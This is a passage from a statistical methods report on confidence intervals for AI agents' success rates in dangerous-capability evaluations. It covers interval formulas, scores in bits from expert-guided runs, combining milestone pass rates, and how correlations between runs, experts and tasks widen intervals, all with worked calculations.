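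*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for detecting when a new version of an agent has become worse, proves a limit on false passes with Clopper–Pearson but uses Wilson in practice, on the grounds that the coverage is similar. The proof does not apply to Wilson. In the example with a true rate of 1.7%, an evaluator using Wilson would wrongly conclude that the rate is above 1.7% in 16% of batches.

Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when one interval has to support an important decision, such as whether an agent's success rate at a dangerous task is below an agreed threshold. Wilson's coverage dips at some true rates, and nobody knows in advance whether the agent's rate is one of them. If it is, good coverage at other rates doesn't help. Wilson is better suited to a chart of many tasks, where readers want intervals that are neither too wide nor too narrow overall.

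The guarantee makes the Clopper–Pearson interval wider. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it is 0.59 wide, while the Wilson interval is 0.50 wide. If only the upper limit matters, the evaluator can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for 3 of 10 is then 0.61, almost the same as Wilson's upper limit, and it keeps the guarantee (worked calculations). More attempts narrow the interval much more than a change of formula does. For 30 of 100, the Wilson interval is 0.22 to 0.40.

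None of these formulas allows for differences between experts or tasks, which widen the interval further.

### Scores in bits

A guided run under expert best-of-N produces a number of bits instead of a pass or a fail. The usual interval for an average of a few numbers is the t-interval,

average ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n scores. The multiplier t is larger than 1.96 because a few scores give only a rough idea of their own spread. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) uses it for five runs of an agent, with t = 2.776. For three runs, t is 4.303.

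Suppose three guided runs of the same task cost 6, 9 and 12 bits. The worked calculation is:

- The average is 9 bits, and the standard deviation is √((9 + 0 + 9)/2) = 3 bits.
- The margin is 4.303 × 3/√3 = 7.45 bits.
- The interval runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 bits.

The ends of the interval convert to success rates of about 34% and 0.001% under 2⁻ᵇ, a 30,000-fold range. The interval is for the average score and doesn't account for the bias of expert bits, so the real success rate could still be outside it.

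The t-interval also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but scores measured in bits do not. Every step adds at least one bit, so a run with two or more steps cannot score below two bits.

Converting the scores from bits to probabilities before averaging can give an interval that includes negative success rates, which are impossible. The three runs correspond to probabilities of 1/64, 1/512 and 1/4,096, which average 0.0059. Averaging the bits and then converting gives 1/512, or 0.0020, only a third as much, but the unbiased estimate from guided runs with random continuation requires averaging the probabilities. The t-interval for those three probabilities runs from −0.015 to 0.027, so more than a third of it lies below zero (worked calculation).

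Arawjo's simulations included scores between 0 and 1. In some, 70% of the scores were zero, as might happen in a batch of guided runs with many failures. With 15 scores, the t-interval covered the true average 88% of the time, and its lowest coverage was 38%. A version computed on a log-odds scale, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1, had 95% coverage with 15 scores and never less than 90%. It would probably be less reliable with three scores, two of them zero.

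Runs graded in a few fixed categories are easier to handle. Hariri and colleagues extend the credible interval to such grades by giving each category one imaginary result in advance, as the uniform prior does for success and failure. Suppose ten runs include five failures, three half-successes worth 0.5 and two full successes. Adding the imaginary results gives counts of 6, 4 and 3. The estimated average grade is (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/13 = 0.38, and their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11 (worked calculation). Partial credit uses information that a pass-or-fail count discards, but the result describes the average grade, not the chance of finishing the task.

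### Why resampling three runs doesn't help

A bootstrap can't produce values beyond those already observed, though it seems to avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Three scores can be resampled in 3³ = 27 equally likely ways. One of them picks the lowest score three times, and its probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at the bottom. The same is true of the highest score at the top. For runs of 6, 9 and 12 bits, the 95% bootstrap interval for the average is therefore 6 to 12, the full range of the data (worked calculation).

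The range from the lowest to the highest of three runs contains the median of the underlying distribution only 75% of the time. Each run has a 50% chance of landing above the median, so the range misses it with probability 1/8 because all three runs land above, and with probability 1/8 because all three land below. More resampling doesn't change this, because it only reuses the same three runs.

With n runs, the range from lowest to highest covers the median with probability 1 − 2/2ⁿ, whatever the shape of a continuous distribution:

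| Runs | Coverage of the median by the full range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 93.75% |
| 6 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

The range from the lowest to the highest run needs at least six runs to serve as a 95% confidence interval for the median (worked calculation). AISI shades this range in its chart of progress on The Last Ones. The range is a cautious interval if it comes from ten runs, but an unreliable one if it comes from three.

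This method can also include failed guided runs, which have no finite number of bits, because the evaluator only has to rank them above every successful run. If one of six runs fails, the interval has a lower limit but no upper limit. With ten runs, the evaluator can use the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest score, which still contains the median 97.9% of the time (worked calculation). Both limits are then finite even if one run fails.

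## How are uncertain steps combined into an interval for the whole task?

An agent's success rate on a whole task is the product of its success rates at the steps, and the evaluator usually has only a few attempts at each one. Suppose an expert judges ten completions at each of four steps and accepts 8, 5, 9 and 2 of them. The point estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072. Four methods can put a 95% interval around that number, and their results differ a lot (worked calculations):

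| Method | 95% interval | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Log-scale approximation | 0.017 to 0.30 | About 95% coverage in large samples, none in small ones |
| Bonferroni-adjusted step limits | 0.0003 to 0.54 | At least 95% coverage |
| Draws from beta distributions, uniform priors | 0.014 to 0.20 | 95% probability, for someone who accepts the priors |
| Buehler limits, ordered by the product | At least as wide as 0.0025 to 0.31 | At least 95% coverage |

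The same calculations apply to ten attempts at each of four milestones.

### Adding up variances on a log scale

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, and the variances of independent terms in a sum simply add. The share of passes at one step has variance p(1 − p)/n. For small errors, the variance of its logarithm is that figure divided by p², or (1 − p)/(np). Aho (2015), in *Derivation of a Confidence Interval for π1c × π2*, goes through this derivation for two proportions, and each further step adds one more term. For the four steps above, the worked calculation is:

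- The terms are 0.2/8 = 0.025, 0.5/5 = 0.1, 0.1/9 = 0.011 and 0.8/2 = 0.4, which add up to 0.536.
- The standard error is √0.536 = 0.732, and 1.96 × 0.732 = 1.435.
- Since e^1.435 = 4.2, the interval runs from 0.072/4.2 = 0.017 to 0.072 × 4.2 = 0.30.

Expressed in bits, the estimate is 3.8 ± 2.1.

The last step contributes three quarters of the variance. If the evaluator made 30 more attempts there and the share of passes stayed the same, the interval would shrink to 0.028–0.19. Ten more attempts at each of the other three steps would shrink it only to 0.019–0.28. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when the number of attempts at each step is proportional to √((1 − p)/p). That would split 40 attempts across the four steps as about 5, 10, 4 and 21 (worked calculations). The evaluator would need a separate pilot to set these numbers, because changing the sample sizes in response to the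 results can bias the estimate.

This method breaks down when an agent passes none or all of its attempts at a step. A step with no passes has an infinite variance, which happens in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of trials if the last step has a true pass rate of 0.2 and is attempted ten times. A step with ten passes out of ten has a variance of zero. If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each of four steps, its whole-task rate is 0.81, but in 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of trials it passes all 40 attempts and the interval shrinks to the single point 1 (worked calculations). The documentation for Aho's software, *Confidence interval for the product of two proportions*, also warns that the method performs poorly when sample sizes are unbalanced. This is probably most serious when the hardest step has the fewest attempts.

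### Multiplying adjusted limits

A cruder method is to calculate an exact interval for each step, then multiply the four lower limits together and the four upper limits together. The product of the true rates is sure to lie between the results if all eight limits hold. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the Bonferroni adjustment allows each limit a risk of 5%/8 = 0.625%. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the four steps are then (worked calculation):

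| Passes | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.363 | 0.988 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.468 | 0.999 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.012 | 0.637 |
| Product | 0.0003 | 0.54 |

The coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rates are, and this remains true even if the results at different steps are correlated.

Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, explains why multiplying ordinary limits without the adjustment doesn't guarantee the stated coverage. With two independent steps, two 90% limits both hold with a probability of at least 0.9², or 81%, so the product is guaranteed only 81% coverage. Its actual coverage may well be higher, because a limit that is too high at one step can be offset by one that is too low at another.

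The adjusted interval is valid but wider than necessary. Its lower end would be correct only if the agent had been very lucky at all four steps. If the true success rate at each step were at its lower limit, the chance of doing at least this well at every step would be 0.00625⁴, less than two in a billion (worked calculation).

### Multiplying draws from beta distributions

DeepMind's method for milestones is Bayesian. It gives every milestone a beta prior and works like this:

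1. The evaluator updates each prior on the passes and failures. With a uniform prior, 8 of 10 gives Beta(9, 3).
2. The software draws one success rate at random from each milestone's updated distribution and multiplies the draws.
3. It repeats this many thousands of times.
4. The average of the products is the estimate, and the value that 97.5% of them fall below is the upper limit.

If an agent succeeds on 8, 5, 9 and 2 of 10 attempts at a task's four steps, and each step's success rate has a uniform prior, the average estimate for the whole task is 9/12 × 6/12 × 10/12 × 3/12 = 0.078. The middle 95% of estimates runs from about 0.014 to 0.20 (worked calculation).

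Bache (1976), in *Approximate Confidence Limits for a Product of Independent Positive Random Variables*, used an earlier version of this calculation to find limits for the chance that a ship's sonar would detect a submarine. The data came from NATO exercises that gave separate counts for each range of distances. Bache used uniform priors too, but approximated the distribution of the product's logarithm instead of drawing from it. The largest error in the 10% limits, compared with exact values, was 0.012 for one factor and 0.0014 for two. Bache also cautioned that the uniform prior was "far from being universally accepted".

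The choice of prior matters more as the number of steps grows. A uniform prior on one step is fairly neutral, but the product of eight uniform draws averages only 1/256, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is less than one in a million. An evaluator who uses this prior for each step is therefore almost certain, before seeing any data, that the agent will usually fail an eight-step task.

Ten attempts per step are not enough to overcome this. Suppose the agent passes all 80 attempts at the eight steps. The worked calculation is:

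- Each step's updated distribution is Beta(11, 1), with an average of 11/12, so the estimate is (11/12)⁸ = 0.50.
- Minus the natural logarithm of a Beta(11, 1) draw follows an exponential distribution with rate 11. The sum over eight steps has a gamma distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 0.314 to 1.311.
- The interval therefore runs from e^−1.311 = 0.27 to e^−0.314 = 0.73.

No other result could produce a higher interval, so if the agent's true rate is 0.96, this 95% interval has zero coverage. With 100 attempts per milestone, as in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a perfect record gives an estimate of 0.92 and an upper limit of 0.966, which still excludes a true rate of 0.97 (worked calculation).

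One remedy is to choose step priors whose product is uniform. This works because a draw from Beta(a, b) times an independent draw from Beta(a + b, c) follows Beta(a, b + c). For eight steps, the priors are Beta(1, 1/8), Beta(1 + 1/8, 1/8) and so on up to Beta(1 + 7/8, 1/8). After ten passes out of ten at every step, the product follows Beta(11, 1), as it would after ten successful end-to-end runs with a uniform prior, and the interval is 0.72 to 0.998. But using these priors means assuming that most steps are easy. For four steps with 8, 5, 9 and 2 passes out of ten, the equivalent priors raise the estimate from 0.078 to 0.12 (worked calculations). With ten attempts per step, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

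### Buehler's exact limits

In 1957, Robert Buehler published a method that has guaranteed coverage without the waste of Bonferroni. It extends the Clopper–Pearson idea from one success rate to several. Li describes the lower limit, which works like this for a task with steps:

1. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a way to rank all possible results from worst to best, such as by the product of the observed shares.
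2. For any candidate set of step rates, the software calculates the chance of a result that ranks at least as high as the observed one.
3. It keeps every set for which that chance is above the allowed error, for example 10% for a 90% limit.
4. The lower limit is the smallest product among the sets it keeps.

The limit can be too high only if the software discards the true rates. It discards them only if, at those rates, the chance of a result ranked at least as high as the observed one is 10% or less. Such results occur in at most 10% of trials, so the limit is too high in at most 10% of trials.

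Li's main example is an engineering system that works only if both of its components do. One component passed 6 of 6 tests and the other 8 of 8. No result ranks higher, so the calculation needs only the chance of a perfect record, r₁⁶ × r₂⁸, where r₁ and r₂ are the components' true success rates. Because r₂ is at most 1, r₂⁸ is no larger than r₂⁶, so the chance is at most (r₁r₂)⁶. For the chance to exceed 10%, r₁r₂ must be greater than 0.1^(1/6), or 0.681, which is the 90% lower limit. The product gets this low when the second component never fails and all failures come from the one with fewer tests.

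For the same data, Bonferroni gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/6) × 0.05^(1/8) = 0.607 × 0.688 = 0.417. If the two steps had success rates of 0.607 and 0.688, the chance of a perfect record would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, far below the 10% needed to rule those rates out (worked calculation). Bonferroni's limit is also much lower than Buehler's when there are failures. For 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 successes, Li's lower limits are 0.315 with Buehler's method and 0.144 with Bonferroni.

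The advantage grows with the number of steps. These worked calculations give 95% intervals for an agent that passes ten of ten attempts at every step:

| Steps | Uniform prior on each step | Bonferroni | Buehler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 to 0.998 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.91 | 0.13 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.000002 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 |

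Buehler's limit stays at 0.69 however many steps the task has, because the chance that every trial of every step succeeds depends only on the product of the steps' success rates. Ten successful end-to-end runs give the same limit.

The limits also depend on how the possible results are ranked. Take 8, 5, 9 and 2 passes out of 10 again, with results ranked by the product of the pass rates. An agent that always passes the first three steps and passes the last with probability 0.0025 has a whole-task rate of 0.0025. It has a 2.5% chance of passing the last step at least once in 10 attempts, which would give a product of at least 0.1, above the observed 0.072. The lower limit therefore can't be above 0.0025. If the agent instead passes the last step with probability 0.31, it has a 2.5% chance of never passing that step, so the upper limit can't be below 0.31 (worked calculations). This is odd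 because neither agent could have produced the observed failures at the first three steps. A different ranking might give a narrower interval, but the evaluator has to choose it in advance.

For a dangerous capability, the upper limit usually matters more than the lower limit. According to *Buehler confidence limits and nesting* (Kabaila and Lloyd, 2004), Buehler's upper limit is the smallest one that has guaranteed coverage and never decreases as the chosen statistic rises. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) describes a similar construction for functions of several independent binomial rates other than products.

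To compute the limit, the software has to find the smallest product among all sets of rates that pass the 10% test. A search that stops too soon reports a limit that is too high. In the example with 6 of 6 and 8 of 8, a search might stop at rates of 0.85 and 0.85 and report 0.7225. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.9, the true product is 0.72, just below the reported limit. A perfect record has an 11.3% chance at those rates, so coverage falls below 89%. Li's algorithm avoids stopping too soon by discarding a region only after proving that nothing in it could lower the limit. Li also calculated the coverage for three pairs of true rates from all 63 possible results, and found 94% for one pair and 100% for the other two, against a target of 90%.

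The hardest of Li's examples took about 0.3 seconds, but none had more than two components. Li calls the number of components the main unresolved constraint. A four-step task with ten attempts per step has 11⁴ = 14,641 possible results, which is manageable, but a 20-step task has more than 10²⁰.

### Runs lost partway through

In some trials, a group of runs starts together and only those that pass one step go on to the next, instead of each step getting a fresh batch of attempts. If no run is interrupted, splitting the task into steps adds nothing, because the evaluator can count the runs that complete the task. But a server crash or an exhausted budget may interrupt some runs.

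Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early. *Beta Product Confidence Procedure Confidence Intervals and Discrete Data* (Fay and Brittain, 2022) sets out a beta product method for survival data that can be applied to runs. The upper limit comes from multiplying together one draw per step, each from a beta distribution whose parameters are the step's number of passes plus 1 and its number of failures. The lower limit comes from multiplying that product by one more draw, from a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of runs still going and 1.

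Suppose ten runs start a two-step task. Eight pass the first step, but three of those eight are then lost in a crash. Three of the remaining five pass the second step, so the estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The upper limit comes from Beta(9, 2) × Beta(4, 2) and the lower limit from the same product times Beta(3, 1), giving a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.84. Dropping the crashed runs would give 3 of 7, or 0.43, which is too low because all three crashed runs had already passed the first step.

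Fay (2013) says in *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution* that the method reduces to Clopper–Pearson when no runs are lost. It also guarantees coverage for one pattern of planned losses. For losses unrelated to the outcome, simulations show coverage at or above the stated level but do not prove it. The method would not be safe if runs that were doing badly were more likely to crash.

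### Why splitting a task reduces variance

When an evaluator tests two milestones separately, they can pair every attempt at the first with every attempt at the second. A hundred attempts at each give 10,000 pairs of results, while 100 end-to-end runs give only 100. The 10,000 pairs overlap, so they contain less information than 10,000 independent runs, but still much more than the 100 end-to-end runs. Testing the milestones separately costs about the same if the software stops each attempt as soon as it passes or fails its milestone.

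For the earlier example of two milestones that the agent passes one time in 20, the exact worked calculation is:

- The square of one observed share averages 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.002975.
- The shares are independent, so the square of their product averages 0.002975² = 8.85 × 10⁻⁶.
- Subtracting the square of the true rate, (1/400)² = 6.25 × 10⁻⁶, leaves a variance of 2.60 × 10⁻⁶.
- For 100 end-to-end runs, the variance is (1/400) × (399/400)/100 = 2.49 × 10⁻⁵, which is 9.6 times as high.

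Højmark and colleagues' general proof approximates the variance of a product as p² times the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(Npᵢ), where pᵢ is the pass rate at milestone i, p is the product of these rates, and N is the number of attempts at each milestone. This is the same sum as on the log scale. It omits the terms in which two or more shares vary together, so the variance here is slightly too low and the ratio is 10.5 instead of 9.6. The error can be much larger in long tasks. With 20 steps, pass rates of 0.5 and ten attempts at each step, the approximation gives a variance of 2 times p², while the exact figure is 1.1²⁰ − 1 = 5.7 times p² (worked calculation).

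Their conclusion is still right. The exact variance leads to the same inequality (worked calculation):

- Write x for 1/N. The variance of the product is V(x) = [p₁² + p₁(1 − p₁)x] × [p₂² + p₂(1 − p₂)x] × … − p².
- Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of x with no negative coefficients. The constant term is p², which cancels. So V(0) = 0, and V is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards.
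- At x = 1, each bracket equals pᵢ, so V(1) = p − p² = p(1 − p).
- A convex curve lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, so V(1/N) is at most p(1 − p)/N. That is the variance of N end-to-end runs.

With one attempt per milestone the two variances are equal, because the product is then 1 only if every attempt passes.

Each additional milestone reduces the variance by less than the one before. If the end-to-end rate is 1 in 400 and each of the equally hard milestones is attempted 100 times, the variance is 9.6 times lower with two milestones than with 100 end-to-end attempts, 27 times lower with four, 43 times lower with eight and 53 times lower with 16 (worked calculation).

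### What all four methods assume

The success rate for the whole task equals the product of the step success rates only if every successful run passes the same steps in the same order. Agents often find other routes, which is why milestone intervals did not contain the final-answer success rate on seven of ten tasks. Guided runs with random continuation also leave out successes that pass through rejected completions, so only the lower limit of their interval is valid for the end-to-end success rate.

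The attempts at each step must also be independent, and reusing starting states can violate this. Højmark and colleagues started each attempt at a later milestone from a randomly chosen success at the previous one. On the agent script task, attempts at the second milestone shared only seven starting states, so any weakness in those states affected many attempts.

Suppose half of all successes at the first milestone leave the agent in a state from which it passes the second milestone 40% of the time, and the other half leave it in a state from which it never does. The average pass rate at the second milestone is then 20%. With one attempt from each of 100 independent starting states, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. With seven states reused for 100 attempts, it is about 0.085, and more attempts from the same seven can't bring it below 0.076 (worked calculation). Subset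 simulation, the engineering method that Højmark and colleagues compare with milestones, takes random steps from earlier successes to reach new states instead of only copying those successes, but it isn't obvious how to do that with an agent's half-finished work.

The last assumption is that the measured path represents the others. The counts 8, 5, 9 and 2 come from a single guided run, whose later steps depend on the completions chosen earlier. In the earlier example with two kinds of acceptable completion, the true success rate is 0.25, but a single guided run follows one kind and estimates either 0.4 or 0.1. Even with thousands of samples at every step, all four methods would give a narrow interval around 0.4 or 0.1 that excludes 0.25 (worked calculation).

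## How do differences between runs, experts and tasks widen the interval?

Results that share a run, an expert or a task tend to be too high or too low together. They contain less information than the same number of independent results, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. For example, sixty steps from three runs may contain only as much information as about six independent observations, and three runs guided by one expert may contain little more than a single run.

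### Sixty steps in three runs

Suppose an expert guides an agent through three runs of 20 steps each, and the evaluator wants the average number of bits per step. The formula for independent observations divides the variance of a single step by 60. But steps in the same run affect one another. If the agent misreads a file at step 3, the expert may have to look far down the list during many later steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs with a human label on every step, includes this dependence in its labelling rules. Once an agent makes an error, annotators mark every later step that depends on it as harmful, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

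*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared 60,000 runs on coding tasks and found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, after which small differences grow into different solution strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the same pattern, with the most variation on tasks that involve several applications.

If any two steps in a run have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

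1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of steps per run. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. It comes from adding up covariances, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, do for repeated runs of one task. For the steps of one run, the worked calculation is:

- The variance of a sum of m steps is the sum of the covariances of all m × m pairs of steps.
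- The m pairs that match a step with itself contribute σ² each, and the other m(m − 1) pairs contribute ρσ² each.
- The total is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent steps would give mσ².

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 60 steps are equivalent to 60/10.5 = 5.7 independent ones. If the standard deviation of a single step is 1.5 bits, the standard error of the average is 0.63 bits instead of 0.19. Longer runs would hardly help, because three runs are equivalent to at most 3/ρ = 6 independent steps, and even 1,000 steps per run would give 5.99. But each additional 20-step run adds about 1.9 independent steps (worked calculations).

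The value ρ = 0.5 is only an example. At ρ = 0.1, the 60 steps would provide as much information as about 21 independent steps. Neighbouring steps are probably more alike than distant ones, in which case ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of steps within a run. No published guided trial appears to report ρ, and three runs are too few to estimate it well.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by reducing each run to one score and calculating the interval from the three scores. Each guided run with random continuation already produces one estimate, and dependence between the steps doesn't bias it. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole runs rather than individual steps.

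### Differences between experts

Runs guided by the same expert share that expert's standards. One expert may accept any sensible-looking command, while another may want to see a plan first. According to the 2024 ten-task comparison, expert bits depend heavily on the expert and are hard to reproduce. Højmark and colleagues made three guided runs per task but did not report how much scores varied between experts.

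Let σ_E be the standard deviation of different experts' long-run average scores, and σ_R the standard deviation of repeated runs by one expert. If e experts do r runs each, the variance of the overall average is

Var = σ_E²/e + σ_R²/(er).

More runs per expert reduce only the second term. Suppose σ_E is 3 bits, which is a factor of eight in the estimated success rate, and σ_R is 2 bits. The worked calculation for three runs is:

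- If one expert does all three, the scores vary only from run to run, so the evaluator calculates a standard error of about 2/√3 = 1.2 bits. The true figure is √(9 + 4/3) = 3.2 bits.
- If three experts do one run each, the true figure is √(9/3 + 4/3) = 2.1 bits.

The design effect gives the same answer. Two runs by the same expert have a correlation of 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69, so the design effect for three runs is 1 + 2 × 0.69 = 2.4. The three runs are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs.

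If the scores follow normal distributions, a 95% t-interval from three runs by one expert contains the average over all experts only about 74% of the time. With ten runs by the same expert, coverage falls to about 35%, because the extra runs narrow the interval but leave it centered near that expert's own average (worked calculations).

One expert provides no information about σ_E. The expert's deviation from other experts is the same in every score, so nothing in the data reveals it. With two experts, the evaluator has a single difference from which to estimate σ_E, and the t-multiplier is 12.7. If the two experts average 8 and 11 bits, the overall average is 9.5 with a standard error of 1.5, and the interval is 9.5 ± 19 bits. That includes impossible negative totals. These worked calculations compare several ways of dividing up the runs:

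| Experts | Runs each | Total runs | True standard error (bits) | t-multiplier | Typical 95% margin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | none | none |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | none | none |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.3 | 12.7 | 29 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 4.30 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.9 | 4.30 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.57 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.26 | 2.6 |

Six experts with one run each give a margin about an eighth as wide as two experts with three runs each.

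Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar ceiling in 22 agent benchmarks. In their analysis, scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, take the place of experts. Where the small number of scaffolds was the main source of uncertainty, adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

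A condition that shifts all models' scores equally doesn't change their ranking. An evaluator who wants to compare two models should therefore have the same experts guide both. With three experts and one run per expert and model, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 bits if the same experts guide both models and 2.9 bits if each model has its own three experts (worked calculation). The calculation assumes that a strict expert is equally strict with both models.

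Differences between experts affect a lower limit from guided runs with random continuation less than they affect expert bits, because only the lower limit is valid whatever standard the expert applies.

### How often people agree that a step makes progress

Nobody appears to have measured σ_E for guided runs, but several studies have measured how often two people agree when they judge an agent's steps. They report Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

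In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected labels on agents that operate a computer through its screen, in 305 tasks with an average of about nine subgoals. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's labels. Agreement between the two (κ) was 0.869 on whether a step makes progress and 0.940 on whether it completes a subgoal. Progress is harder to judge because, as in one of their examples, a step can add a new function to a program but also introduce a bug, which makes either answer defensible.

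Fan and colleagues had two experts label 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). Both could see official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. However, they did not simply copy the models' labels, which matched their final labels only 67% to 72% of the time.

People sometimes disagree about whether a whole run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, two annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with κ between 0.77 and 0.88.

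These figures sound reassuring, but a κ of 0.8 is compatible with very different scores. Suppose two experts agree on 90% of completions. In this worked calculation, the evaluator multiplies the acceptable shares over 20 steps:

- If the disagreements go both ways equally, each expert accepts 50% of completions. Their products are the same on average, and κ is 0.80.
- If all the disagreements go one way, one expert accepts 55% and the other 45%. κ is again 0.80, but the products differ by a factor of (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55. That is 5.8 bits.

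To calculate the interval, the evaluator needs to know how strict each expert is, which κ doesn't measure. The evaluator can find out by giving all the experts the same batch of completions before the trial and comparing the share each one accepts.

Experts in guided trials probably agree less often than the annotators in these studies did. The annotators read finished runs and could see what each step led to, whereas an expert guiding a run judges commands that the software hasn't executed yet.

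Language models could serve as cheap additional judges, but they are still weaker than people at judging progress. Wang and colleagues scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the human labels. The best configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol for judging progress scored 74.7, while people scored 94.1. On completed subgoals it nearly matched people, scoring 94.3 against their 97.6.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

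The interval has to account for differences between tasks if an evaluator tests an agent on ten tasks that stand for a wider class, such as cyberattacks on company networks, because ten other tasks from that class could have given a different score. If the evaluator wants to know only how well the agent does on those ten tasks, only variation between runs matters.

Milletarì and Kundu show the difference with simulated data. They drew success rates for 20 tasks evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 0.4825, with three possible standard errors:

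| What the standard error covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Variation between runs only, for these 20 tasks | 0.020 |
| All 400 runs, treated as independent | 0.025 |
| Variation between tasks and runs, for the wider class | 0.073 |

The design effect accounts for most of the gap between 0.025 and 0.073. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance across tasks is 1/12 and the average variance within tasks is 1/6, so two runs of the same task have a correlation of 1/3. With 20 runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 19/3 = 7.3, which multiplies the standard error by 2.7 (worked calculation). In their sample, the factor was 2.9.

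An interval that accounts for differences between tasks treats the tested tasks as random draws from a wider class of tasks. But evaluators usually choose tests of dangerous capabilities deliberately, and if the chosen tasks are unrepresentative, more runs won't correct that.

Both kinds of variation are large in measurements on real agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt questions from GAIA, mostly 64 times per question. Højmark and colleagues adapted four tasks from the same benchmark. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task, so it can serve as ρ in the design effect. The values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest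 questions, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time and about 70% of the variance was between runs. GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.629.

When runs of the same task are highly correlated, repeating the task adds little information about the wider class of tasks. At a correlation of 0.774, ten runs of a task give as much information as 1.3 independent results, and at 0.304 they give as much as 2.7 (worked calculation). It is therefore better to spread a fixed number of runs over more tasks. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. With 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each.

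More capable models are not necessarily much more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two benchmarks. All the models often succeeded on a task in one run and failed it in another, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers measured consistency by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, so a task that an agent solves in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

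They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. Guided trials need random sampling to get different completions at each step. Højmark and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so guided runs probably vary more.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a model's score on a whole coding benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the evaluator picked. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, to plan the number of runs, with a target reliability of 0.8. The average of k runs has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so reaching 0.8 takes at least 4(1 − ρ)/ρ runs. On GAIA, that means ten runs per task at the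 lowest ρ, 0.304, and two at the highest, 0.774 (worked calculation).

*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, accounts for variation between tasks and between runs with a two-stage bootstrap. It first resamples the tasks with replacement, then resamples the three runs within each chosen task. An evaluator could resample experts and then their runs in the same way, but a bootstrap works poorly with only three experts, as it does with only three runs.

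### Partial pooling across a few tasks

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks ten times each and passes 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 times. An evaluator can estimate each task's pass rate separately, which is noisy with only ten attempts, or pool the results and estimate 15/50 = 30% for every task, which ignores real differences between tasks.

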